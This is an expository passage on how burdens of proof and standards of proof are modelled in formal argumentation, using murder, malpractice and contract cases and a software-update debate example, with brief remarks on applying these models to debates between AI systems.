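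Walton examines evasion with a short dispute in which Alfred alleges that Bob stole Kathy's rake and Dana denies it:

1. Dana asks why Alfred believes that Bob stole the rake.
2. Alfred says that Bob took it from Kathy's yard.
3. Dana asks for support for that.
4. Alfred says that Mary saw Bob take it.
5. Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past.
6. Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake.
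7. Dana says that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought it.

At step 6, Alfred could have argued that Mary's old lies are a poor reason to distrust her now, or asked Dana to prove that Mary had lied. Instead he tries to shift the burden of proof. Hamblin's rule does not prevent this, since step 5 is an assertion and the rule only governs replies to "why?". The attempt fails because Dana has a strong answer, which is that nobody can steal what already belongs to them. Walton decides the dispute at its closing stage, using the burden and standard of proof that the parties fixed at the start. Dana wins even if the stronger case needs to be only slightly stronger.

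Alfred's evasion might have worked if Dana had not had the bill of sale, but Prakken's 2005 rules would stop it earlier. With Alfred's allegation as the topic, Dana has only cast doubt on it, so Alfred's demand for proof of the opposite replies to nothing in the dispute and is illegal. Alfred remains the current loser until he answers the objection to Mary or supports his claim in another way. If he does neither, Dana's objection is a dropped argument.

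In Prakken's adjudication model, Alfred may make the demand openly, as a counter-challenge to Dana's opening question. The adjudicator must then either rule the counter-challenge out of order or decide at once which side has the burden of production. This suits cases where the party who denies a claim has better access to the evidence.

Some writers doubt that such rules are necessary. Walton cites Hahn and Oaksford, who accept a burden of proof for the dispute as a whole but question the need for one on each claim, because they think failing to prove a particular claim has relatively little effect on the outcome. Walton observes that parties trying to persuade each other already have plenty of incentive to support the claims their case depends on. That incentive may be enough when the audience can see the evasion, but a judge who reads only the argument graph would not see it, because step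 6 is a question and adds no argument to the graph.

### Stopping before the arguments run out

None of these rules determines when a debate should end. Prakken leaves that to be agreed or decided outside the rules, because a party can almost always look for more evidence, and a party that wants to filibuster can challenge the premises of every new argument. Any verdict therefore depends on when the debate is stopped.

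The computer scientist Ronald Loui defended verdicts of this kind. In *Process and Policy*, Loui (1998) argues that formal disputation is an appropriate basis for reasoning that accounts for computational limits. In the technical report that preceded the article, Loui (1992) specifies the conditions as bounded resources and a serial search, and rejects the idea that process and disputation are inessential to reasoning. *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, a set of lecture slides by Prakken (1998), summarises a wider view that Loui shares with other authors, that a decision is rational if it results from a fair and effective procedure. The procedure then accounts for limits on time and computing power, so the logic need not. On this view, a result can be justified when the procedure stops, even if further argument would have overturned it.

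Most of Loui's protocols already had a kind of relevance rule, under which each move had to change the "current opinion" about the main claim. Loui worked out that opinion by applying a logic to everything said so far. Prakken objected that this duplicates work and is hard for human users to follow, and used the running status of moves instead. Loui's version has an advantage when software judges the debate, because it can account for an objection that follows from the stated premises even if nobody made it, though someone must first translate those premises into a formal language.

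Loui's justification depends on the procedure being fair, and an equal number of turns does not guarantee that. Each side in version A had two turns, and the opponent won by having the last one. An extra turn for the proponent would give the proponent that advantage instead. Fixed-depth debates between AI systems have the same problem. It would be fairer to end the debate when the party whose turn it is has no further reply, so that the only unanswered arguments in the record are dropped ones.

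A reply can take almost no effort. In the 2005 protocol, an unanswered "why?" counts as a successful attack, so a proponent with one more turn in version A could ask why anyone should trust the call log. O2 would fall, P1 would stand again, and the opponent would have to answer. A debate that continues until somebody has nothing to say may therefore never end, and one with a fixed limit favors whoever asks the last question. Walton exempts statements that both sides accepted as common knowledge at the start, and a stricter version of his system forbids challenges to them. This would prevent some pointless questions, but the parties would not have agreed in advance on something like the reliability of a call log.

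In Prakken's adjudication model, the adjudicator may end the pleadings after either side's turn, including immediately after O2, and then decides the dispute. When deciding, the adjudicator can raise objections that neither party made, even to a premise that nobody disputed. An adjudicator who knew that the log came from an older build could therefore reject O2. In competitive debating this would count as intervention, and it helps only if the adjudicator knows enough to find the missing reply. An adjudicator who doesn't can see from the record that the proponent was due to speak, but still needs a rule for deciding which side loses.

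## A murder charge and a plea of self-defence

A woman finds a robber in her house, shoots him intentionally and kills him. She says that he was threatening her with a gun, and the prosecution says that he was already running away. The evidence on this point is evenly balanced, but the court still has to reach a verdict, and in most legal systems it must acquit. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, use this case to show how a burden of proof can determine the verdict when an argument graph does not.

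In law, intentional killing is murder unless the killer acted in self-defence. Three different burdens determine what each side has to do about this rule and its exception.

### Three burdens in one trial

The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue or lose that issue at once. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, apply it to a murder trial. The prosecution must first produce evidence of killing and of intent. If it has no evidence of one of them, the judge rules against it as a matter of law, and a jury never considers the issue. The prosecution does not have to anticipate every possible defence, so the accused woman must produce evidence of self-defence. If she produces none, and killing and intent are established, the court convicts her.

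The standard for this burden is low. Some courts ask for a "scintilla of evidence", others for enough that reasonable people could disagree.

The burden of persuasion, which settles any issue still in doubt at the end, lies on the prosecution in a criminal trial. It covers killing, intent and the absence of self-defence. So the woman has to raise self-defence but never has to prove it. Once she has raised it, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did not act in self-defence. (In civil cases, a party who relies on an exception usually has to prove it as well.)

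No legal rule allocates the tactical burden. A party has it whenever that party would probably lose if no more evidence were presented, and the burden can move back and forth many times.

| Evidence so far | Likely result if the trial stopped here | Who has the tactical burden |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and intent | conviction | defence |
| The defence adds evidence of a threat | acquittal | prosecution |
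| The prosecution adds evidence that the robber was running away, and the two sides balance | acquittal | prosecution |
| The prosecution adds enough to remove reasonable doubt | conviction | defence |

In the third row, the prosecution has replied but still bears the tactical burden. It has to persuade, so a tie is enough for the defence.

Writers disagree about whether the burden of production also moves. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) suggests that it can shift back and forth during a trial. Prakken and Sartor think this view confuses the burden of production with the tactical burden, because a burden of production plays no further part once a party has met it. The distinction is useful for judging debates. A debater who fails to meet a burden of production loses the issue for breaking a rule. A tactical burden only gives a debater a strong reason to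 speak next, which they can't do if the debate ends before their turn.

### The evidence as a graph

Calegari and Sartor build their arguments from rules of the form "if this, then presumably that". The case has eight arguments in three groups:

- "Killed" and "Intent", which together lead to "Murder".
- "Threat", which leads to "Self-defence", which leads to "Not murder".
- "No threat", which leads to "Not self-defence".

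An attack on a step is also an attack on everything built on it, so "No threat" attacks "Threat", "Self-defence" and "Not murder". Arguments with contradictory conclusions attack each other unless one has priority. The only priority here is "Not murder" over "Murder", because the exception overrides the rule, so the arrow between them runs only from "Not murder" to "Murder".

Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, apply their logic to each stage of a case to find what the outcome would be if the case ended there. Grounded semantics can be used in the same way. After the prosecution's opening evidence, nothing attacks "Murder", so it is accepted. When the defence adds its evidence of a threat, "Not murder" is accepted and "Murder" is rejected. Up to this point, the labels agree with the law.

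Then the prosecution adds "No threat". "Threat" and "No threat" attack each other with equal strength, so neither gets a label. This in turn leaves "Self-defence", "Not self-defence", "Not murder" and finally "Murder" unlabelled. Only "Killed" and "Intent" are still accepted. The graph gives no verdict on the charge, although the legally correct result is an acquittal.

Treating every undecided claim as rejected would acquit the woman, but it would also favour whoever disputes a claim in every other kind of case, including those where the law puts the burden of proof on that party.

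### Revising only the undecided labels

Calegari and Sartor's solution first computes the grounded labels. It then keeps every "accepted" and "rejected" label and revises only the undecided ones, according to who has the burden of persuasion.

Let φ be the conclusion of an undecided argument A, and ¬φ its opposite. Φ is the set of conclusions that carry a burden of persuasion, and B ≻ A means that B has priority over A. IN\* and OUT\* are the labels "accepted" and "rejected" after the second stage. The conditions in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* can then be rearranged into two tests:

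- A *prevails* if every argument for ¬φ is rejected, apart from any that A has priority over, and every argument that A directly builds on is accepted. In symbols, B ∈ OUT\* for every B with conclusion ¬φ and A ⊁ B, and A′ ∈ IN\* for every A′ ∈ DirectSub(A).
- A *fails* if an accepted argument for ¬φ has priority over it, or if an argument that it directly builds on is rejected. In symbols, there is a B ∈ IN\* with conclusion ¬φ and B ≻ A, or there is an A′ ∈ DirectSub(A) with A′ ∈ OUT\*.

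Many arguments neither prevail nor fail, and the burden of persuasion decides what happens to them.

| Where the burden lies | A is accepted | A is rejected | A stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's conclusion (φ ∈ Φ) | if it prevails | if it does not prevail | never |
| On the opposite conclusion (¬φ ∈ Φ) | if it does not fail | if it fails | never |
| On neither | if it prevails | if it fails | in all other cases |

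An argument with the burden of proof must therefore clearly defeat its rival, which only has to avoid a clear defeat. The burden also applies to the steps that support the conclusion. If the prosecution's case against self-defence depends on a witness whose reliability is in doubt, the prosecution has not met its burden, even if its conclusion would otherwise outweigh the defence's.

For the shooting, Φ contains "Killed", "Intent" and "Not self-defence". "Killed" and "Intent" were accepted in the first stage and stay accepted. The other labels follow in order:

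1. "Threat" and "No threat" carry no burden. Neither prevails, because the other is not rejected, and neither fails, because the other has no priority. Both stay undecided.
2. "Not self-defence" carries a burden and builds on "No threat", which is undecided. It does not prevail, so it is rejected.
3. "Self-defence" is the opposite of a burdened conclusion, so it only has to avoid failing. The step it builds on, "Threat", is undecided but not rejected. "Self-defence" is accepted.
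4. "Not murder" has priority over "Murder" and builds on "Self-defence", which is now accepted. It prevails and is accepted.
5. "Murder" fails, because "Not murder" is accepted and has priority over it. It is rejected, and the court acquits.

The result is legally correct, but the plea of self-defence is accepted while the threat it rests on remains undecided. Calegari and Sartor allow this, since one can accept a conclusion because of the burden of proof and still be unsure of its premises. They also define an optional final step, which adjusts the labels until every argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected. After that step, "Threat" is accepted too. Accepting it goes further than an acquittal requires, because nobody has established that the robber threatened her with a gun.

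### Acquittal without a finding of self-defence

An acquittal does not require the court to find that the woman acted in self-defence. In Prakken and Sartor's model of burdens in structured argumentation, balanced evidence in a criminal case leaves both "self-defence" and "not self-defence" undecided. (They accept the opposite of an unproved claim only where the law has inverted the burden.)

Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, also leave self-defence undecided. They put the burden on "Murder" itself and replace the 2020 conditions with these:

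- An argument with a burden attacks one with the opposite conclusion only if it has priority. An argument without a burden attacks as long as the other does not have priority over it.
- An argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected.
- An argument with a burden is rejected exactly when at least one attacker is accepted or undecided, that is, when some B that attacks it is in IN or UND. Without a burden, at least one attacker has to be accepted (B ∈ IN).
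- If several labellings satisfy these conditions, the right one is the one with the most undecided arguments.

"Not murder" is undecided and attacks "Murder". Because "Murder" carries a burden, an undecided attacker is enough to reject it.

| Argument | Grounded semantics | 2020 conditions, burden on "Not self-defence" | 2021 conditions, burden on "Murder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed, Intent | accepted | accepted | accepted |
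| Threat, No threat | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Self-defence | undecided | accepted | undecided |
| Not self-defence | undecided | rejected | undecided |
| Not murder | undecided | accepted | undecided |
| Murder | undecided | rejected | rejected |

The later version seems better suited to judging debates because it distinguishes a claim that nobody has established from one that somebody has refuted. If a debate does not establish that an update is safe, a user should not conclude that the update is dangerous.

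But the burdens from 2020 do not work with the conditions from 2021. If the burden is on "Not self-defence" and not on "Murder", the later conditions reject "Not self-defence" but leave "Self-defence" undecided, because "No threat" still attacks the step beneath it. "Not murder" then stays undecided, and "Murder", which no longer carries a burden, is undecided as it was at the start.

Anyone who programs these conditions should also watch for errors in the published texts. In one example in the 2020 paper, someone starts from a burdened claim and derives its opposite. The paper labels the final step undecided, but its own conditions would reject that step because it builds on a rejected one. The starting claim would then have no surviving attacker and would have to be accepted, which would make the final step accepted and the starting claim rejected again, so no set of labels satisfies the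 conditions. The 2021 conditions avoid the contradiction by rejecting the starting claim and leaving the rest undecided. *Burden of Persuasion* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2023) restates those conditions but requires the fewest undecided arguments where the original requires the most. This looks like a misprint, since it would force a choice between the two sides of the Nixon diamond even when neither carries a burden.

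Even the 2021 version fails on some loops. If three burdened arguments attack one another in a circle, each has to be accepted or rejected, and no assignment works. *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation* (Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, 2021) addresses this limitation with a model that works on any argument graph and lets a burden fall on any argument in it. If one consistent set contains only burdened arguments and a rival set only unburdened ones, the model selects the unburdened set.

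### An unanswered argument keeps its label

These models settle ties, but an unanswered argument is not in a tie. It is accepted in the first stage, and the second stage does not change that. The later conditions give the same result, because the argument has no attacker that could be accepted or undecided.

Suppose the prosecution's last piece of evidence is a recording that appears to show the robber running away, and the trial closes before the defence can respond. If the recording has priority over the woman's account, "No threat" attacks "Threat" and nothing attacks "No threat". Grounded semantics therefore accepts "No threat" and rejects "Threat", "Self-defence" and "Not murder". It also accepts "Murder", whose only attacker it has rejected. The woman is convicted even though the prosecution had the burden of persuasion on every issue and the recording might have been from a different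 night.

A simplified procedure in Pisano and colleagues' software shows why. The program computes the grounded labels and checks each argument that carries a burden of persuasion. If the argument is rejected or undecided, the program adds a new argument that attacks it for failing to meet its burden, then recomputes the labels. If the argument is already accepted, the program adds nothing. An argument can therefore meet its burden just because the other side had no time to answer it.

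In a real trial the defence would have a chance to challenge the recording, and the models assume that this has already happened.

### What the burden of production adds

The burden of production is more relevant because it applies to an argument whether or not anyone has attacked it. Calegari and Sartor say this burden is met by evidence that would establish the claim if there were no counterarguments. This standard requires more than a scintilla of evidence, and it resembles the prima facie test that some debate theorists would apply to dropped arguments.

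Their formal models do not carry out this check. Calegari and colleagues assume the parties have met their burdens of production, so every factual claim enters the graph with enough support to stand if nobody disputes it. Prakken and Sartor think the burden of production cannot be defined in purely logical terms, because it is part of the procedure. Somebody has to rule on the evidence before the graph is used.

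In version B of the software-update dispute, the opponent gave no evidence for O3, "It removes an encryption check", and the proponent never answered it. If the opponent has the burden of production for objections, the judge can strike out O3, and P1, "The software update is safe to install", is accepted again. The judge could do the same if the opponent had raised O3 in the last turn.

But P1 and P2 are also bare assertions. A judge who demanded evidence for every claim would have rejected P1 before the opponent said anything. Criminal law avoids this problem by specifying which facts the prosecution must support and which the defence must raise. A debate would need a similar list, or a rule that a claim needs support only once somebody questions it.

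The burden of production also does little to address O2, the cut-off argument in version A. The opponent cited a call log, which is some evidence that the login module calls the changed function. The log would probably meet even the stricter standard, and so would an invented log unless the judge checked it. The problem in version A is that the proponent has no chance to reply.

Prakken and Sartor quote one legal definition that takes account of whether a party had a chance to reply. It describes the burden of production as an obligation to show sufficient evidence "if called upon to do so", so a party who never had a turn has not failed to meet the burden. A similar debating rule would penalise silence only after a turn to reply, and so would treat dropped and cut-off arguments differently. It would still not determine what a cut-off argument is worth. A judge could treat such an argument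 as denied, as Rule 8(b)(6) treats an allegation in the last pleading, and then use the burden of persuasion to settle the tie.

### The software update with a burden of persuasion

The two-stage labelling can be applied to version A by treating P2 (the login module does not call the changed function) and O2 (it does) as arguments of equal strength for opposite conclusions. Adding an arrow from P2 back to O2 creates such a tie and, with the other arrows unchanged, leaves all four arguments undecided.

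Suppose first that the proponent has to show that there is no call. Because O2 is not rejected, P2 does not prevail and is therefore rejected. O2 only has to avoid failing, and it is accepted because P2 has no priority over it. O1's only attacker has now been rejected, so O1 is accepted and P1 is rejected.

If the opponent has to show that there is a call, the positions are reversed, with O2 rejected and P2 accepted. P2 defeats O1, so P1 stands.

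| Argument | No burden | Proponent must show that there is no call | Opponent must show that there is a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: the update is safe to install | undecided | rejected | accepted |
| O1: it breaks the login module | undecided | accepted | rejected |
| P2: the login module does not call the changed function | undecided | rejected | accepted |
| O2: the call log shows that it does | undecided | accepted | rejected |

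The 2021 conditions give the same labels. In each case the burden effectively removes one of the two arrows between P2 and O2. When the burden is on the proponent, the labels match version A as first drawn, so the opponent can still win with a last-minute argument, which now only has to be as good as the one it answers. When the burden is on the opponent, the labels match the debate that stopped before O2, so a last-minute argument that is only as good as the one it answers doesn't help the opponent.

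The burden of proof could also fall on the main claim, that the update is safe. P1 is then rejected under both sets of conditions. Under the 2020 conditions, the claim that the update is not safe is also accepted, whereas under the 2021 conditions O1, P2 and O2 remain undecided.

Neither model can determine who should have the burden. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses an example from outside the courts, given by the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if persuaded that the investment is profitable. If M remains in doubt, M does nothing, which is what B wanted, so A bears what Wigmore called the "risk of non-persuasion". The proponent bears the same risk if a user will install the update only when persuaded that it is safe. The case for this default is weaker if waiting is also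 dangerous, for example because the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

Hahn and Oaksford have objected to the "hasty transference" of legal burdens to everyday argument, which has much less structure than a trial. Wigmore himself thought the two differed radically in one respect, which is that legal rules divide the issues between the parties in advance. Everyone at a murder trial knows that the prosecution must prove killing and intent, and that self-defence is an exception. Nobody has divided the issues this way for the software update. The proponent might have to show the absence of a call, or the opponent might have to prove the call as an exception. When the evidence is tied, this choice alone decides whether P1 stands.

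## A malpractice suit in which the doctor must disprove negligence

A patient is injured during an operation and sues the doctor for compensation. He has to prove the injury. In most such suits he would also have to prove that the doctor was negligent, but Italian law reverses that burden, so she has to prove that she was not. If the evidence about her conduct is evenly balanced, she has to pay him compensation.

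In the murder trial, the prosecution had the burden of persuasion on every issue, but in this suit each party has it on at least one issue. Prakken and Sartor point out that almost no existing logic for arguments can represent a burden divided this way.

### When raising a doubt is not enough

One example is a contract dispute in which the plaintiff claims that the defendant accepted his offer, so they have a contract. She replies that she was insane when she accepted it. In Dutch and Italian law, insanity is an exception to the rule that an offer and its acceptance create a contract, and the party who pleads it must produce evidence and persuade the court. The defendant produces a written medical statement, but the plaintiff brings evidence that it may not be authentic, and the judge ends up unsure. The court must find for the plaintiff because the defendant has failed to prove insanity.

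The argument game for grounded semantics gives the opposite result. The plaintiff made the opening claim, so he is the proponent for the whole game. His evidence about the medical statement only raises a doubt, which is not enough for a proponent, so he may not use it and loses.

Prakken (2001) found faults in both approaches then available for modelling legal argument. The logics could not shift a burden from one party to the other, and the models of legal procedure shifted it with every counterargument, although only some counterarguments have that effect in law. Prakken and Sartor illustrate the difference with another version of the contract case. The defendant denies that she accepted the offer, and the plaintiff calls two witnesses who say she did, relying on the generalisation that two witnesses who agree are usually telling the truth. If the defendant attacks their credibility, she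 too is arguing for an exception, but to this common-sense generalisation rather than to a legal rule. The plaintiff still has to prove acceptance, so the defendant only has to raise sufficient doubt.

### Switching roles from issue to issue

Prakken's solution was to let the players switch roles during the game. Each party starts with a list of the statements on which it has the burden of persuasion, and the plaintiff begins as proponent. Whenever the current opponent argues for a statement on their own list, they become the proponent for that statement and must clearly defeat the other side's replies.

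| Move in the contract case | Ordinary game | Game with role switching |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff: she accepted my offer, so there is a contract | plaintiff is proponent | plaintiff is proponent |
| Defendant: I was insane, as this medical statement shows | defendant is opponent | defendant becomes proponent, because insanity is on her list |
| Plaintiff: the statement may not be authentic | illegal, because it only raises a doubt | legal, because the plaintiff is now the opponent |
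| Result if the evidence is balanced | defendant wins | plaintiff wins |

The lists have to be fixed before the game starts, and the parties cannot challenge them.

### Arguing about who has the burden

In real cases the parties dispute who has the burden. The 2007 version of the game by Prakken and Sartor therefore treats "the defendant has the burden of proving insanity" as a statement that players can argue for and against like any other. A player may now choose to act as proponent or opponent at any point. The opponent's role is easier, because raising a doubt is enough, but the other side can answer that the burden lies on the player who raised the doubt. If that answer succeeds, the doubt has no effect.

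Two players who each think the other has the burden could repeat the same doubts forever. To prevent this, the rules forbid the plaintiff, but not the defendant, to repeat an argument in that situation. The plaintiff eventually has to argue that the defendant has the burden and win that argument outright, because if the reasons on the two sides are balanced, the plaintiff keeps the burden on the main claim. The players can then dispute who has the burden for any statement used to settle the first dispute, and so on to any depth.

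Prakken and Sartor proved that the 2007 game, with these extra moves, accepts exactly the arguments that the earlier game would accept if its lists had included the successful claims about burdens from the start.

An Italian case shows how much can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Archaeological finds in Italy belong to the state unless they became private property before a 1909 statute took effect. The authorities found a Mr L. with several such items, and he said they had been unearthed before 1909 and that he had inherited them. The state first prosecuted him for archaeological theft. At the end of the trial, "absolute uncertainty" remained about when the items had been unearthed, and the court acquitted him. It reasoned that an accused person cannot have the burden of persuasion on a fact that would prevent a conviction.

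The state then sued him for the items. The civil courts, up to the Court of Cassation in 2006, held that he had to prove the date of the find. He could not, so he lost them. The same fact was uncertain in both proceedings, but the results differed because the courts put the burden of proof on different parties.

*Weast v. Schaffer* raised the same kind of question. The parents of a disabled child thought the education programme offered by their school district was inappropriate, and wanted the district to pay for a private school. The statute did not specify who had to prove what. The parents argued that the district should have the burden, because it knew more about the programme and because schools would then put more resources into such programmes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court placed the burden on the parents, following the ordinary rule that it falls on the party who seeks relief. The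 Court thought the law already gave parents enough access to information. It accepted that schools might spend more on the programmes, but answered that litigation and administration would also cost more, and that the legislature had amended the statute several times to reduce those costs.

The parents' point about knowledge could apply to debates between AI systems. If only one debater can inspect the code of a software update, the other may be unable to meet a burden of proof. The Court's answer also applies, because the organisers could give both debaters access to the code.

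*Burden of Persuasion in Meta-Argumentation* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) presents a later model that lets software work out such allocations. The model uses two connected graphs. The first contains the ordinary arguments, including arguments about who has a burden. The second contains arguments about whether each burdened argument has met its burden. An attack in the first graph has no effect if either the attacker or its target has failed to meet a burden.

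### Default and inverted burdens

Nobody had found a Dung-style semantics for the role-switching game, that is, a way to read its results off a graph of arrows. In 2011, Prakken and Sartor avoided the problem by keeping the ordinary semantics and changing the rule for drawing the arrows. Their rule depends on a distinction between two kinds of burden:

- A *default burden* usually falls on the main claim and on whatever a party says in support of it. A party who fails to meet it has left the statement unproved, and the court may remain agnostic about whether it is true.
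- An *inverted burden* falls on a statement in the other side's counterargument, such as the doctor's statement that she was not negligent. If she fails to meet it, the court accepts the opposite, that she was negligent.

The difference matters only when a party fails to meet the burden. According to Prakken and Sartor, courts never invert the burden of persuasion in criminal cases, but may do so in civil ones. Calegari and colleagues write that the law sometimes moves a burden to the other party, either to protect a weaker party against abuse or because the other party is better able to provide the evidence.

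### Three conditions for drawing an arrow

The 2011 model gives each argument A a weight w(A) and represents the standard of proof as a margin β, how much stronger an argument has to be than its rival. For preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, β is 0, so an argument only has to be slightly stronger than its rival. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, β is large.

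Suppose that A and B have opposite conclusions. The graph contains an arrow from A to B if A meets the condition for the kind of burden on its conclusion:

| Burden on A's conclusion | A defeats B if |
|---|---|
| inverted | w(A) > w(B) + β |
| default | w(A) ≥ w(B) |
| none | w(A) + β ≥ w(B) |

If A contradicts an earlier step of B and not its final conclusion, w(B) is the weight of the argument up to that step.

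In Prakken and Sartor's examples, an argument's burden determines which of the three conditions it must meet, even though they join the conditions with "or else". When the doctor's argument is exactly as strong as the patient's, it fails the first condition but would meet the third, and they conclude that it does not defeat the patient's argument.

Under these conditions, an inverted burden always settles a conflict between two arguments. If A has an inverted burden and B has none, B defeats A when w(B) + β ≥ w(A). This holds exactly when A does not defeat B, so the graph always contains exactly one arrow between them. If A has a default burden, both arrows appear whenever w(A) lies between w(B) and w(B) + β, and grounded semantics then leaves both arguments undecided unless another argument breaks the tie.

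### The malpractice suit in numbers

In Prakken and Sartor's version of the suit, the patient argues that he had appendicitis, that an operation for it is not risky, and that the doctor was therefore negligent. The doctor replies that her good past record shows she was not negligent. The patient receives compensation only if he was injured, which nobody disputes, and the doctor was negligent. This is a civil case, so β = 0.

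| Weight of "negligent" | Weight of "not negligent" | Doctor must disprove negligence (inverted) | Patient must prove negligence (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | negligence and compensation rejected | negligence and compensation rejected |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | negligence and compensation accepted | negligence and compensation accepted |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | negligence and compensation accepted | negligence and compensation undecided |

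The burden makes a difference only in the last row. If it is inverted, the doctor's argument needs a weight above 0.5 to defeat the patient's, but it has exactly 0.5. The patient's argument has no burden and only has to equal the doctor's, so the graph contains a single arrow, from the patient's argument to the doctor's. If the burden is not inverted, the patient's argument has a default burden and the doctor's has none. Each argument then only has to equal the other, so both arrows appear and nothing is decided. The patient still loses, because a court awards compensation only if he has established his claim. The graph does not show that result, so somebody has to apply the default verdict after reading the labels.

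With β = 0, the burden affects the result only in an exact tie. Such ties may be common when a judge compares the arguments, since a judge may often be unable to tell which is stronger, and Prakken and Sartor treat their numbers as shorthand for comparative judgements. Software that scores arguments to several decimal places would rarely produce an exact tie, so the burden would hardly ever matter. A wider margin, such as β = 0.2, would make it matter more often. A doctor with an inverted burden would then lose even if her argument had a weight of 0.55 and the patient's 0.45.

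### The criminal standard as a wide margin

Prakken and Sartor use a margin of 0.8 for the criminal standard. In an example where the accused pleads self-defence, the prosecution has a default burden on "no self-defence", and "self-defence" has no burden.

| Weight of "no self-defence" | Weight of "self-defence" | Arrows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | only from "no self-defence", since 0.05 + 0.8 < 0.95 | "no self-defence" and punishment accepted |
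| 0.7 | 0.3 | both, since 0.7 ≥ 0.3 and 0.3 + 0.8 ≥ 0.7 | both statements and punishment undecided |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | only from "self-defence", since 0.4 < 0.6 | "self-defence" accepted, punishment rejected |

The published text has "justified", the paper's term for accepted, for the second row. This must be a mistake, because the two statements contradict each other and the paper's analysis of the case requires "defensible", which corresponds to undecided. The court acquits in the second and third rows, but self-defence is established only in the third.

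The example leaves out one part of the definition. Under the criminal standard, the model adds an unanswerable objection to any burdened argument whose weight is below a minimum α. Prakken and Sartor do not give α a value in the example, but they assume that an argument meets the criminal standard only if its weight exceeds 0.9. If α were 0.9, the objection would strike out the prosecution's argument in the second row, and self-defence would be accepted instead of undecided, but the accused would go free either way.

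The minimum weight, like a burden of production but unlike the margin, applies even if the other side never replies. A debate judge could therefore use it to remove a weak unanswered argument. Prakken and Sartor's *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof* describes a similar step in which the adjudicator excludes evidence too weak to support its conclusion.

### How far an inverted burden reaches

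The doctor could add that the operation was risky, citing medical tests that showed the patient had bad circulation. The patient might then cite other tests that showed good circulation. The law only requires the doctor to disprove negligence, so it is not obvious who has the burden of proof about the patient's circulation.

Prakken and Sartor think the inverted burden should pass to the statements that support the doctor's case. She would then bear the burden on both circulation and risk, and the patient would bear none for denying them. If the two sets of tests were equally convincing, the doctor would lose on circulation and therefore on risk. Prakken and Sartor only sketch this idea and leave a formal definition to later work. Until one exists, the user of the model has to assign these burdens by hand.

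In the two-stage labelling of *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, doubt about an earlier step in an argument counts against the party with the burden. In the paper's malpractice example, a doctor counts as diligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but it is unclear whether she did. Without a burden, the labelling accepts only that the patient was harmed. With the burden on the doctor, it rejects "not negligent" and accepts "negligent", even though it leaves open whether she followed the guidelines.

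Calegari and colleagues reach the same verdict without finding the doctor negligent. In their example, she failed to diagnose a cancer, which spread and became incurable, and nobody knows whether she ordered all the tests the guidelines required. Under their rule, a doctor who causes harm is liable unless she was diligent. They label "diligent" as rejected, "liable" as accepted and "not diligent" as undecided. Prakken and Sartor's rule makes negligence a condition for compensation, so the patient receives nothing unless the doctor's failure to meet her burden of proof also establishes negligence.

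What follows from failing to meet a burden therefore depends partly on how the rule is written. In *Burdens of persuasion and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2021) call a burden "adversarial" if failure to meet it establishes the opposite of what the party had to prove.

### What the judge has to supply

The main advantage of the 2011 model is that it still produces an ordinary Dung graph. Burdens and standards affect which arrows appear, and any of Dung's semantics then works unchanged. But changing the rule for arrows could have side effects. An earlier version of the framework provably satisfied certain consistency conditions, and Prakken and Sartor had not yet checked whether the new one does.

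Somebody still has to supply the weights, margins and burdens. Kampik and colleagues consider it unfeasible to put numbers on arguments and attacks in many legal uses. Prakken and Sartor would accept a verbal judgement such as "stronger, but not by enough". This is more realistic, but it still assumes that a judge can compare the two arguments.

Some arguments cannot be compared in this way. For tax purposes, Italian law presumes that a sale of real estate between spouses is a gift. In an example from Prakken and Sartor, John sells a house to his wife Mary, and the tax office relies on this presumption. John then proves that Mary paid the full price by cheque. Prakken and Sartor think it makes no sense to ask whether the presumption outweighs the cheque, because the presumption is a legal instruction, not evidence about what happened. It stops applying once John provides good enough evidence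 against it. If the tax office then shows that John returned the money, there is evidence on both sides to weigh, and the burden of persuasion decides the case if the two sides are evenly balanced.

Kampik and colleagues' model uses burdens of proof but no weights. In their malpractice example, the doctor's expert cites a leading journal to show that the treatment usually works. The patient's expert replies that a better treatment exists, and the court's expert objects that this reply rests on too small a part of the literature. The doctor's expert has already implied that one leading journal is enough, which answers the objection. The three arguments therefore attack one another in a circle, and the first also attacks the claim that the doctor is liable. Grounded semantics leaves everything undecided. Kampik and colleagues use a more permissive semantics that accepts one argument from the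 circle at a time, which gives three possible outcomes. Their method keeps only the two that include liability, because the doctor has the burden of proving her diligence.

### Weights for unanswered arguments

In version B of the software-update dispute, the proponent never answered O3, "It removes an encryption check". If O3 counts as an argument that the update is not safe, its conclusion contradicts P1, and the 2011 conditions compare the weights of the two arguments. Suppose P1 has a default burden and a weight of 0.5, and O3 has a weight of 0.2 because the opponent gave no evidence for it. With β = 0, O3 is too weak to defeat P1, so P1 stands even though the proponent never answered the objection. With β = 0.4, each defeats the other, so P1 is undecided and nobody has established that the update is safe. A higher standard for safety therefore allows a weaker unanswered objection to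 block the update.

Dutch and Italian civil courts treat dropped claims more strictly. Prakken and Sartor describe a *burden of contesting*, under which the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not contest, even without evidence. In their formal account, such a claim becomes a premise that no counterargument can attack. Dutch courts also impose a *burden of claiming*. The judge disregards an exception unless the defendant claims it at the first possible stage. A debate with both rules would penalise a party for leaving claims unanswered and limit what it could save for its last turn.

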